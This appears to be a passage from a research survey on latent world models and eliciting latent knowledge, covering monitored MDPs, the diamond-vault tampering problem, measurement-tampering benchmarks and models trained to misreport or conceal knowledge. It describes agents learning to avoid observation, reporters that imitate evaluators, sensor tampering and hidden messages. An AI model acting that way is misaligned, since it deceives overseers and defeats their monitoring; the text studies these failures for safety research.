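*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends standard reinforcement learning to cases where rewards are sometimes hidden. In a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), a monitor determines when the agent sees its reward. A household robot, for instance, gets feedback only when its owner is home or a sensor is in range. Spilling water is equally bad when nobody is watching, but the robot sees no penalty. If it counts missing rewards as zero, it can learn to avoid being watched.

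A Mon-MDP is simpler than Kosoy's setting in that the agent sees the full state. Parisi and colleagues show that the agent can learn an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, it can reach any state from any other, every reward eventually becomes visible, and the monitor never alters a reward.

If some rewards stay hidden forever, many reward functions fit everything the agent could observe. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if one policy is optimal for all of these functions. This condition is weaker than the invariance condition at the start of this section, because the value of the goal may differ between reward functions as long as the same policy is optimal for each.

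In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm for unsolvable problems. It first tries hard to observe every reward, then treats any it has never seen as the lowest possible. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The agent can never observe the third path's outcome, so it takes the gold. They prove that the algorithm comes close to the best worst-case policy after a polynomial amount of experience.

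The same pessimism could make a threshold safe in rotated coordinates, but only by making it very restrictive. If designers want one true variable to stay at or below 3 but don't know its direction, they can guarantee this only by requiring ‖z‖ ≤ 3. With 512 independent standard Gaussian variables, the typical length of z is about 22.6, so this rule would exclude practically every ordinary situation.

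Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried guessing the hidden rewards instead. A simulated robot waters plants in a room, and a neural network learns to predict the reward from the steps on which the robot sees it. When the robot could give up 0.2 reward per step to see its rewards, it soon learned enough to stop doing so and came close to the best possible return. When it saw rewards only in the left half of the room, it watered the plants in the right half equally well. Formally, this problem is unsolvable because the robot's observations don't rule out that the plants on the right should stay dry. The network succeeded because the rewards were the same on both sides.

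The researchers then added cacti to the right half only and penalized the robot for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different. The network's mean squared error on hidden rewards was more than two billion times its error on visible ones. Without cacti, the ratio was 1.004.

In a final experiment, the robot could learn about both plants and cacti in the left half, but the right half also held unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks and had the robot plan for the most pessimistic of ten randomly drawn ones. It watered one unfamiliar type about 80% less often than a robot without this precaution, and watered ordinary plants somewhat more. Two other unfamiliar types got no water from any version of the robot, and nothing in its experience could have shown whether they needed it.

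## How can labels tie a latent state to what people mean?

Designers who don't know which coordinates training has produced can fit a readout to labelled examples, such as kitchen scenes with thermometer readings. Whether they can trust that readout depends partly on the number of labels, but much more on which scenes are labelled.

### When a few hundred labels are enough

Suppose the latent state is an invertible linear image of the true variables, z = Ms. Klindt and colleagues prove this for an ideal LeJEPA encoder, where M is a rotation or reflection. If the goal quantity is linear too, q = w·s, then q = r·z for some list of weights r. The designers don't know M, but each labelled scene gives them one linear equation for r:

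r·z₁ = q₁, r·z₂ = q₂, …

If the latent state has d coordinates, exact labels on d scenes with linearly independent latent states determine a linear readout uniquely. With 512 coordinates, 512 such thermometer readings (513 if the readout includes a constant) determine the readout everywhere, even at temperatures nobody has measured. The designers need far fewer readings than M has entries (262,144) because they need only one quantity.

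Noise raises the number. If each label has an independent error of standard deviation σ, and the N labelled latent states come from a standard Gaussian, least squares gives a readout whose mean squared error on similar scenes is

σ² d / (N − d − 1).

With a thermometer that is typically off by 5 °C, 1,025 labels give a readout that is also typically off by 5 °C. Reducing the readout's typical error to 1 °C takes about 13,300 labels. The error also grows in proportion to the length of z, so it triples at a latent state three times as far from the average. Any safety guarantee that a robot computes from z has to allow for this error separately.

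Determining a nonlinear readout takes many more labels than determining a linear one. A quadratic readout of 512 coordinates has 131,841 coefficients, and a cubic one has about 22.6 million. If the readout can be any smooth function, no finite number of labels determines it, because the function can take any value at an unlabelled state.

A linear readout can be accurate even when the favourable case doesn't hold. If there is a single true variable s and the latent state is z = (s, s²), the first coordinate reads out s perfectly, although z is a curved image of s. Labels at s = 0 and s = 1 fit both coordinates equally well, but at s = 3 the coordinates are 3 and 9. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that even a random feature map, which bends the true variables into a curved surface, can yield a high R² for linear readouts. It recommends also measuring the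 reverse R², the share of the variance in z that a linear function of the true variables explains. In the example, if s is a standard Gaussian variable, the forward R² is 1 but the reverse R² is only 1/3. The reverse test needs labels for all the true variables, which engineers rarely have outside a simulator.

### The diamond and the camera

The count above relies on the labelled latent states pointing in d independent directions. Consider a vault with a diamond and a camera. Let a be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. Suppose the latent state contains both a and b exactly, so the sensors and the encoder have worked correctly. The designers want a readout of a.

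If nobody has tampered with the camera in any labelled scene, then a = b in all of them. Every readout of the form

r_α = αa + (1 − α)b

then fits every label perfectly, whatever the number α. Two such readouts differ by

r_α − r_β = (α − β)(a − b),

which is zero except where the camera is wrong. If a thief leaves a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, then a = 0 and b = 1, and r_α = 1 − α. The readout with α = 1 reports the theft, and the one with α = 0 reports that all is well.

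More labels of the same kind don't help. Each ordinary scene gives the equation for (1, 1) or for (0, 0), so the rank of the system stays at 1 however many labels are added. The labels give no information about the direction (1, −1), just as a velocity sensor gives no information about the cart's position.

The training method then determines α by default. Linear regression by gradient descent, started from zero, converges to the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. With latent coordinates (a, b), this gives α = 0.5. If the encoder represents the camera image on a larger scale, for example as (a, 3b), then α = 0.1 and the photograph scores 0.9. So the readout depends most on the variable with the larger scale in the latent state, whether or not it is the one people meant.

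A single correct label from a scene with a photograph would force α to 1. But a labeller who judges by the camera will label that scene "diamond present", which forces α to 0. If a fraction e of the labels from such scenes is wrong, least squares gives α = 1 − e.

Machine-learning researchers call the vault's problem a complete spurious correlation. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes this as a misleading rule that agrees with the true one on all the training data, so the learner's built-in biases determine which rule it learns. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but give different answers on unlabelled examples from the new situation, then chooses one using a few more labels. Applying this to the vault would require recordings of tampering and someone who knows what really happened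 in a few of them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a research problem around this vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecast videos, and a search picks actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the resulting video. The problem is to train a reporter, a readout that answers questions in words, to reveal what the predictor represents.

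The two reporters that matter most are the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator maps the predictor's internal variables to the human concepts they correspond to, and answers from those. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the forecast video. In the vault, the translator computes a and the simulator computes b. Both give the same answers and have the same training loss on every scene that people judge correctly. If people misjudge a scene, the simulator reproduces their mistake and gets the lower loss.

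*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formalizes this as theorems. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, any training method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. The first theorem proves that a simulator is possible but doesn't give its probability. Its assumptions can be avoided by widening the training data until it includes the evaluator's failures, or by preferring some agents over others that behave identically in training.

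Christiano and colleagues tried to widen the data in three ways, and found a counterexample to each:

- The person who operates the vault writes the labels. Operators know about tricks they planned themselves, even when an observer would miss them. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would also see through those tricks, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.
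- AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can label harder scenes. But it may take far less computation to train a predictor than to turn what it has learned into science that people understand, so the predictor could stay ahead of its labellers.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and label scenes with its help. But that model may have no part that stands for a diamond, which raises the pointers problem of what a person's goal refers to in a model with different concepts.

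The other way out is to change the training objective so that it favours honest reporters among those that fit the labels equally well.

| What training favours | Why this might select a translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a huge predictor, translation can be more complicated than imitating a person |
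| Fast reporters | A translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Human-style reasoning may be cheap on the training questions |
| Reporters that read only early steps of the predictor's computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the image | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Reporters that work with few other predictors | A translator depends on details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and output nonsense for all others |
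| Reporters whose answers are consistent across scenes | A simulator treats each scene separately | A simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks that people are able to make |

A contest in early 2022 drew 197 more proposals, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts into families. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Another family rewards answers that help a second AI system with a task. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding useful information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A third requires the reporter to give similar answers for similar internal states. This fails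 if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but a large change to its meaning.

Some contestants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) develops a similar idea for language models. The designers tell the model how good the oversight is in each training example, and in deployment they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had objected that no training example comes from such an evaluator, so the data don't determine what the model should do when asked for an answer that one would approve.

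All these counterexamples describe conceivable predictors. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the model, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of a single case where it fails. Christiano still put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. A rejected method might work well on the networks people actually train, and experiments could test this.

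### Training on trusted cases, testing on misleading ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds the vault as a set of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault, lets a protector and a robber act, and then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs, the robber takes the diamond while other actions leave a hard rock behind and overwrite the other two measurements, so all three are positive even though the diamond is gone.

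The training data had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% had three positive measurements and no diamond. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, here the probability that a program with a real diamond gets a higher score than one with faked measurements, so chance is 0.5. Four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a readout trained on the true labels. One of the four trains a readout to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, a sign that tampering was probably tried but failed, and then applies it to cases where they all agree.

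The other three datasets were harder. One consisted of stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors. Readouts trained on the trusted stories scored clearly below 0.5, so they tended to rate successful deception above real profit. The labels had tied the readout to some feature that correlated with success in simple stories and with fraud in complicated ones.

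Language models trained to give wrong answers produced more encouraging results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one of the twelve datasets, models prompted with Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained linear readouts on Alice's examples, where "the correct answer" and "what the model will say" coincide, just as a and b do in the vault.

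The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts on Bob's examples, where the truth and the model's output differ. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. So α can be close to 1 in practice. However, while readouts from the middle layers mostly followed the truth, those from later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The models had also learned the facts before they learned to misreport them, and the second round of training changed the weights only slightly. When that training could change all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%.

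More recently, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods under harder conditions. The methods had either no labels for the task or labels only for a much easier one. One task, using Llama 3.1 models, was to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, with a distracting feature added to one solution at random. When a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that agreement is the most prominent of the three features inside the model. Similarly, in the two-coordinate vault, the larger-scale variable gets most of the weight.

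Nearly all methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true. On computer commands, with a training set that was at least 99% harmless, only a readout trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, an unrelated easy task, detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. In real use, nobody has the correct labels, so nobody would notice such a difference until something went wrong.

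A model may also conceal information it has learned. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the most effective methods supplied the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internal state. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trained a model to withhold its knowledge of code vulnerabilities and resist attempts to extract it. Every elicitation method in the evaluation failed, although the model's written reasoning showed signs of the withheld solution. Methods that work on a cooperative model may therefore fail on one whose training favoured concealment.

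### What an accurate readout leaves open

A probe is a readout fitted to a frozen network. It shows that a quantity can be computed from z, but a planner also needs the world model to predict that quantity correctly in simulated futures. Suppose a kitchen robot has an infrared camera, and its encoder stores the pan's temperature twice, in z₁ and z₂. The world model's dynamics update z₁ correctly but leave z₂ unchanged. Both coordinates match the pan's temperature when the encoder computes them from real images. When the model simulates ten minutes over a high flame, z₁ rises from 120 to 280 while z₂ stays at 120, so every plan satisfies a limit on z₂. If the model predicts images from z₁ alone and training checks only the images, training won't correct the error in z₂.

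*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found that latent states with similar probe scores can differ greatly in how useful they are for planning. It compared world models on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In four of them, linear probes recovered the physical state with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90. Planning succeeded in 49% of attempts with the worst of the four and 93% with the best.

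Careful probing can still rule out some mistakes. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits linear and nonlinear probes for each physical variable and compares their errors with that of a control trained on shuffled labels. The control shows how large the error is when there is nothing to learn. This comparison tests whether z contains the information, but not whether the model uses it.

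To find that out, researchers change the internal state and watch what follows. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used probes to find directions that encode constraints in Sudoku and maze puzzles, then erased those directions. The model's behaviour changed little, about as much as it did after erasing random directions. In an exploratory test on a small language model, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) replaced the entire hidden state at one layer with the state from another case. The model next mentioned the answer associated with the replacement state in 70% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A signal that predicts an answer may therefore control only the next mention of it.

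*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for world models. A single change to the latent state must produce the intended simulated future, and the result must differ from the results of making no change, a random change or a change aimed at the wrong target. In the kitchen, raising z₁ by 50 makes the pan glow brighter in the predicted infrared images, while raising z₂ has no effect. This test identifies the right coordinate, which labels on real images could not do.

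Changing the latent state might also separate the diamond from its picture. If a guard later opens the vault, changing the part that represents the diamond should change what the guard finds, while changing the part that represents the picture should alter only the camera's view. One prize-winning proposal for eliciting latent knowledge used this idea. It makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses the reporter's answer, runs the rest of the prediction, and has people judge whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator that checks one fixed part of the state for signs of interference. When it detects them, it outputs what a person would expect if the reversed answer were true. Altering that one part is a smaller change than removing the diamond, so the search selects it. The reporter's answers then make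 sense even though the diamond is still there in the predicted world. Checking what the guard is predicted to find would probably reveal this failure, but only if the missing diamond eventually affects something the sensors can show.

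## Do trained world models keep the information a goal needs?

A planner can enforce a limit on the pan's temperature only if the encoder includes the temperature in the latent state and the learned dynamics update it correctly. Recent studies have measured how well common world models do this in simulated worlds, where the researchers can look up the true state.

### Faithful models

In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s′ be the world state that follows s when the agent takes action a. The learned dynamics f must satisfy

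f(h(g(s)), a) = h(g(s′))

for every state and action, and the encoder must never map two world states to the same latent state. The equation means that simulating a step in latent space gives the same result as taking the step in the world and encoding what the sensors then show.

A latent objective benefits directly. If a readout r is exact on real observations, then in a faithful model

r(f(z, a)) = r(h(g(s′))) = q(s′),

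so it is also exact one step into a simulated future. Repeating the argument covers plans of any length. The condition on the encoder makes every fiber a single world state, so every possible goal quantity is constant on fibers. Designers with one goal in mind need less than that, but they need something like it if they want to reuse the model for goals they haven't thought of yet.

To test the dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded episode, then predicts the latent state H steps ahead from the recorded actions, without seeing any further observations. LRC(H) is the R² between these predictions and the latent states the encoder computes from the real observations at step H. A model that predicts perfectly scores 100% at every H, and one that always predicts the average latent state scores 0%.

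LRC weights each latent coordinate by its variance. If the pan's temperature accounts for 1% of the total variance, LRC can be 99% even when the model predicts the temperature no better than guessing its average would. A collapsed encoder can also score well because its latent states are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fitted nonlinear readouts of each physical variable.

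To compare the two measures, the researchers gave a planner the true simulator of a pole on a cart and added noise to the simulator's dynamics. The readouts stayed perfect, but the planner's reward fell along with LRC. When they added noise to the encoder instead, LRC collapsed but the reward could stay high, so a low LRC doesn't always mean poor control.

### What three trained models kept

The main experiments covered three world models. DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing anything. LeWM is a JEPA that trains without rewards. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright, do the same with a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reach a target with a two-joint arm (Reacher). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model on camera images and, for comparison, on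 the true physical state.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from images with very low LRC, even a few steps ahead. The table gives the LRC on CartPole at ten steps. For the last column, the encoder received the cart's and pole's true velocities along with the images, but the model had to predict later velocities itself.

| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
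| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Reward was a poor guide to these differences. Given a single image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 had an LRC of only 5% at 30 steps but earned 865, almost as much as the 878 it earned from the true state. LeWM had an LRC of 96.7% at ten steps from images but earned only 151, compared with 757 from the true state. Adding velocities raised its reward to just 178. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over a short horizon was not enough to plan the whole movement.

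TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 also train policy and value networks, which may compensate for errors in the latent dynamics. LeWM has neither, so its planner depends entirely on the simulated future. For the planner's objective, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a network to decode the physical state from the latent state z and penalized the decoded state's distance to the goal, because this earned more reward than using distance in latent space.

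The encoders kept positions better than velocities. As a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels, the readouts' errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one image at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control's, because a single image doesn't show velocity. Supplying the velocities reduced the error to 1–2%. Prediction errors on CartPole also grew with speed, which is a problem for a speed limit because the limit matters most at high speeds.

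Missing velocities explain only part of the gap between images and true states. DreamerV3 got worse when it received them, possibly because they were available when it encoded observations but not when it predicted ahead. To isolate another cause, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's true state with up to three layers of a fixed, invertible network, which preserves all the information. LeWM solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three. The readout's position error rose from about 0.5% with one layer to above 1.5% with two. So an encoder can lose precision that a task needs even when its input contains the full state.

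The test data complicate the comparison between models. The episodes used random actions, with bursts of high energy to reach unusual states. Half of LeWM's training data came from the same random policy. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own behaviour, so some of their errors may be due to unfamiliar states, although the versions trained on true states did well on the same test.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested only three model families, in simple deterministic worlds, and present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. In their abstract, they go further and conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. LeWM trained on the true state of CartPole is nearly an exception, with an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps and a reward of 757.

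### How prediction can discard an unstable pole

The scrambling experiment shows an encoder losing precision. Training can also reach its minimum loss with an encoder that discards a variable entirely, as Toso and colleagues prove for linear systems. Suppose a robot balances a pole. The pole's lean θ grows by 10% per step unless the robot corrects it, while the motor's excess speed ω falls by 20% per step:

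θ[t+1] = 1.1θ[t] + a[t]

ω[t+1] = 0.8ω[t] + a[t]

The sensors show both, but the latent state has only one coordinate. Let the encoder output z = ω/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of ω in the recordings. Then

z[t+1] = 0.8z[t] + a[t]/σ

holds exactly, so the prediction error is zero. If ω has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, z is a standard Gaussian, and the anti-collapse term that LeJEPA and LeWM use is also at its minimum. The training loss can't go any lower, yet z contains nothing about the lean.

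The general construction splits the state into a part x_u that doesn't decay and a part x_s that does:

A = [ A_u Δ ; 0 A_s ], B = [ B_u ; B_s ]

where the semicolons separate rows. The zero block means that x_s evolves without any influence from x_u. An encoder z = F x_s with an invertible matrix F therefore has perfect latent dynamics,

z[t+1] = F A_s F⁻¹ z[t] + F B_s a[t],

and for Gaussian x_s, a suitable F makes z a standard Gaussian. The same encoder discards x_u completely.

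No controller can balance the pole from such a latent state. Two runs with the same motor speed, one with the pole upright and one with it leaning by 0.1°, have identical latent states, so the controller takes the same actions in both. The difference in lean grows by 10% per step and reaches almost 12° after 50 steps. Toso and colleagues consider linear systems whose full state can be determined from the sensors and which the actions can stabilize. They prove that a controller acting on the latent state z can succeed if and only if the system is detectable from z, meaning that everything the encoder leaves out decays on its own.

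The construction proves that a bad minimum exists but doesn't show how likely training is to reach it. An encoder that kept the lean instead could also predict perfectly, and the loss might not favour either encoder. In experiments on nonlinear CartPole, with images and direct physical measurements as input, models trained with the standard objective failed one demanding test. A linear feedback controller derived from their learned dynamics near the upright position succeeded in none of ten trials. Planners that searched over action sequences and replanned as they went succeeded in 90–100% of trials with the same models, so the latent states must have contained usable information about the pole even though the learned local dynamics were wrong.

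### Training the encoder to keep it

Toso and colleagues' remedy is to train another network to reconstruct all H actions in a recording from the latent states at its start and end. In a linear system, if the network does this exactly for sufficiently varied actions, the encoder must have kept every direction that the actions can reach within H steps. If it had discarded one, two different action sequences would end in the same latent state, and the network couldn't reconstruct both.

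The information that action reconstruction forces the encoder to keep depends on the horizon. In the pole example, a single action equals σ(z[1] − 0.8z[0]), so one-step reconstruction is perfect even though z omits the lean. Two-step reconstruction is impossible there because two actions can't be recovered from one final number. With two latent coordinates it is possible, but the encoder has to keep both the lean and the motor speed. In general, exact reconstruction requires at least as many latent coordinates as there are numbers in the action sequence. The experiments add reconstruction as a training term but don't require it to be exact.

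That raised the linear controller's success on CartPole from 0% to 100%. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, planning with the true simulator moved the robot forward 14.43 m on average. Planning with models trained on prediction and the anti-collapse term moved it 0.06 m and 0.66 m, and planning with a model trained to reconstruct actions moved it 9.15 m.

Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in a concurrent paper, *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*. They train a decoder to reconstruct the full physical state from latent states predicted many steps ahead. A long horizon forces the model to keep information whose omission causes errors that grow over time. In the pole example, omitting a lean of 0.1° from the encoding causes a reconstruction error of about 4.5° after 40 steps, while the effect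 of omitting the motor speed almost vanishes.

For linear systems, Lutkus and colleagues prove that this works if the horizon is long enough and the latent state has room for every part of the system that doesn't decay. Predicting only latent states doesn't guarantee it, however long the horizon, and neither does reconstructing just one step ahead. They construct cases in which no feedback rule that stabilizes the latent model also stabilizes the real system.

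They also simulated a flexible arm with 40 state variables and one unstable bending motion, starting it bent by up to 122°. A controller from the reconstruction-trained model returned the arm upright, but with a model trained only to predict latent states, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. The analysis assumes that the encoder receives the full state, whereas Toso and colleagues' method needs only sensor data and recorded actions.

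Neither remedy is designed to preserve every quantity a goal might depend on. The iron pan cools by itself, so an encoder could discard its temperature, which the 250 °C limit depends on, and the system could still be stabilized. Action reconstruction also doesn't protect quantities the agent can't influence, such as the tilt of the cart's track. If a goal quantity isn't needed for stabilization, designers need another reason to expect it in the latent state, such as a training term that uses labels to train the model to predict it.

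### Models trained only on reward, value and policy

MuZero's training objective constrains the latent state even less. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes an encoder that turns past observations into a latent state, and a dynamics network that outputs the next latent state and a reward for each action. A third network computes a policy (which actions to consider) and a value (the expected total of future rewards) from the latent state. Training runs the model five steps ahead and penalizes errors in the reward, value and policy. It doesn't require the model to reconstruct observations or match its latent state to the environment's true state.

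This was enough to match AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and to set a record across 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because the model doesn't use capacity on irrelevant detail. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the reward the designers used in training.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, define

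(T_π v)(s) = E[ reward + γ v(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state under π and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same T_π v for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same answers from both models.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze to show what such a model can get wrong. If the only reward comes from reaching the exit, the best achievable value of a position is γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor and d is the distance to the exit. Two positions at the same distance have the same value, so value alone can't determine which of them an action leads to.

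If a vase stands in one of two corridors of equal length, a model that cannot distinguish the corridors can still predict every reward and value correctly. If the designers later add the rule "stay away from the vase", the rule depends on a distinction that training did not require the model to keep. An encoder that maps both corridors to the same latent state fails the first requirement for this goal.

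Each value function provides little information about the dynamics. In a world with 100 states, 100 probabilities describe the outcome of taking an action in a given state. They sum to 1, so there are 99 unknowns. A value function gives one linear equation for these probabilities, so ten value functions can leave 89 unknowns for every state and action. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model remains once the policies cover every action and there are as many independent value functions as states.

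*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model has difficulty evaluating policies it did not encounter in training. A new safety rule usually requires the agent to behave differently, so the model may then be unreliable even for the reward it was trained on.

A reward-trained model does not necessarily discard information unrelated to the reward. The TD-MPC2 models kept positions well, but the reward in those tasks depends on positions, so training encouraged this. If the reward does not depend on a quantity that the goal needs, the training objective does not guarantee that the model will keep it or discard it.

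### Does competence imply a world model?

An agent that can pursue many different goals may have to know more than any one of them requires. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove a version of this idea in *General agents need world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent sees the state at every step and can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or an either-or combination of such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

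Suppose turning the knob lights the kitchen's burner with probability 0.7. The robot must bet on whether the burner will light at most k times or more than k times in the next 100 attempts, and its first action commits it to one bet. A competent robot bets on "at most k" when k is 90 and on "more than k" when k is 50. It switches when k is near 70, so an observer who sees only its choices can infer the probability.

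Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the complete dynamics. For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.065. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to about 0.09. For a rare event with P = 0.001 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the theorem would be little help in estimating the chance of a rare gas explosion. The theorem also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

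In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the dynamics with low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They think this is good for safety because designers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans.

The theorem doesn't contradict the finding that TD-MPC2 can earn a high reward with poor latent dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a separate TD-MPC2 model for each task, so the theorem doesn't apply to those models. Even for a general agent, Richens and colleagues make no claim about how the agent uses the information. The theorem implies only that the policy as a whole contains it, so it may be missing from z, which is all a latent objective can use.

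Experiments show that value functions can contain a lot of information about an environment's dynamics, even when the agent has no explicit world model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents that had no such model, only estimates of how much reward each action would bring for each of several goals. They then searched for the dynamics most consistent with these estimates. In Reacher, the agent's four training goals were all positions for the arm's fingertip. The recovered dynamics were accurate enough to train a nearly optimal policy for a new goal, moving the joints at specified velocities.

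An agent trained only on position goals can contain the information a velocity goal needs. But its inputs already included the joint angles and velocities, and the search used these as its coordinates. Letcher and colleagues state that their results don't cover partially observed worlds, which include a kitchen that a robot observes only through a camera.

Richens and colleagues' theorem has the same restriction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it, and the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals still refer to true states, and the agent can achieve the ones in the proof by acting at random after its first action. It only has to know which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that such an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that if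 the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all.

The kitchen robot could therefore be competent at goals such as "make the image show a browned steak" without knowing anything about the pan's temperature. To be competent at many goals about the temperature itself, it would have to know something about it. But to train or test for that competence, the designers would need a way to tell when the robot had met a temperature goal, such as a thermometer in the pan, and a way to state the goal in terms the robot understands, both of which the theorem assumes.

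## What happens when robots enforce limits on a latent state?

A robot can brown steaks well without tracking the pan's temperature, so designers who want a temperature limit have to add it separately. They can use a latent safety filter, which checks every action the robot's ordinary policy proposes and replaces it when a function of the latent state predicts a violation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a filter for limits that are hard to specify formally, such as "do not spill".

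A formula for that limit would need the position of every sweet in a soft, open bag and a model of how the bag deforms. But anyone can look at a photograph and tell whether there are sweets on the table. The filter turns such judgments into an override in five steps:

1. The encoder turns camera images and the position of the gripper into a latent state z.
2. The learned dynamics f predict the next latent state for any action.
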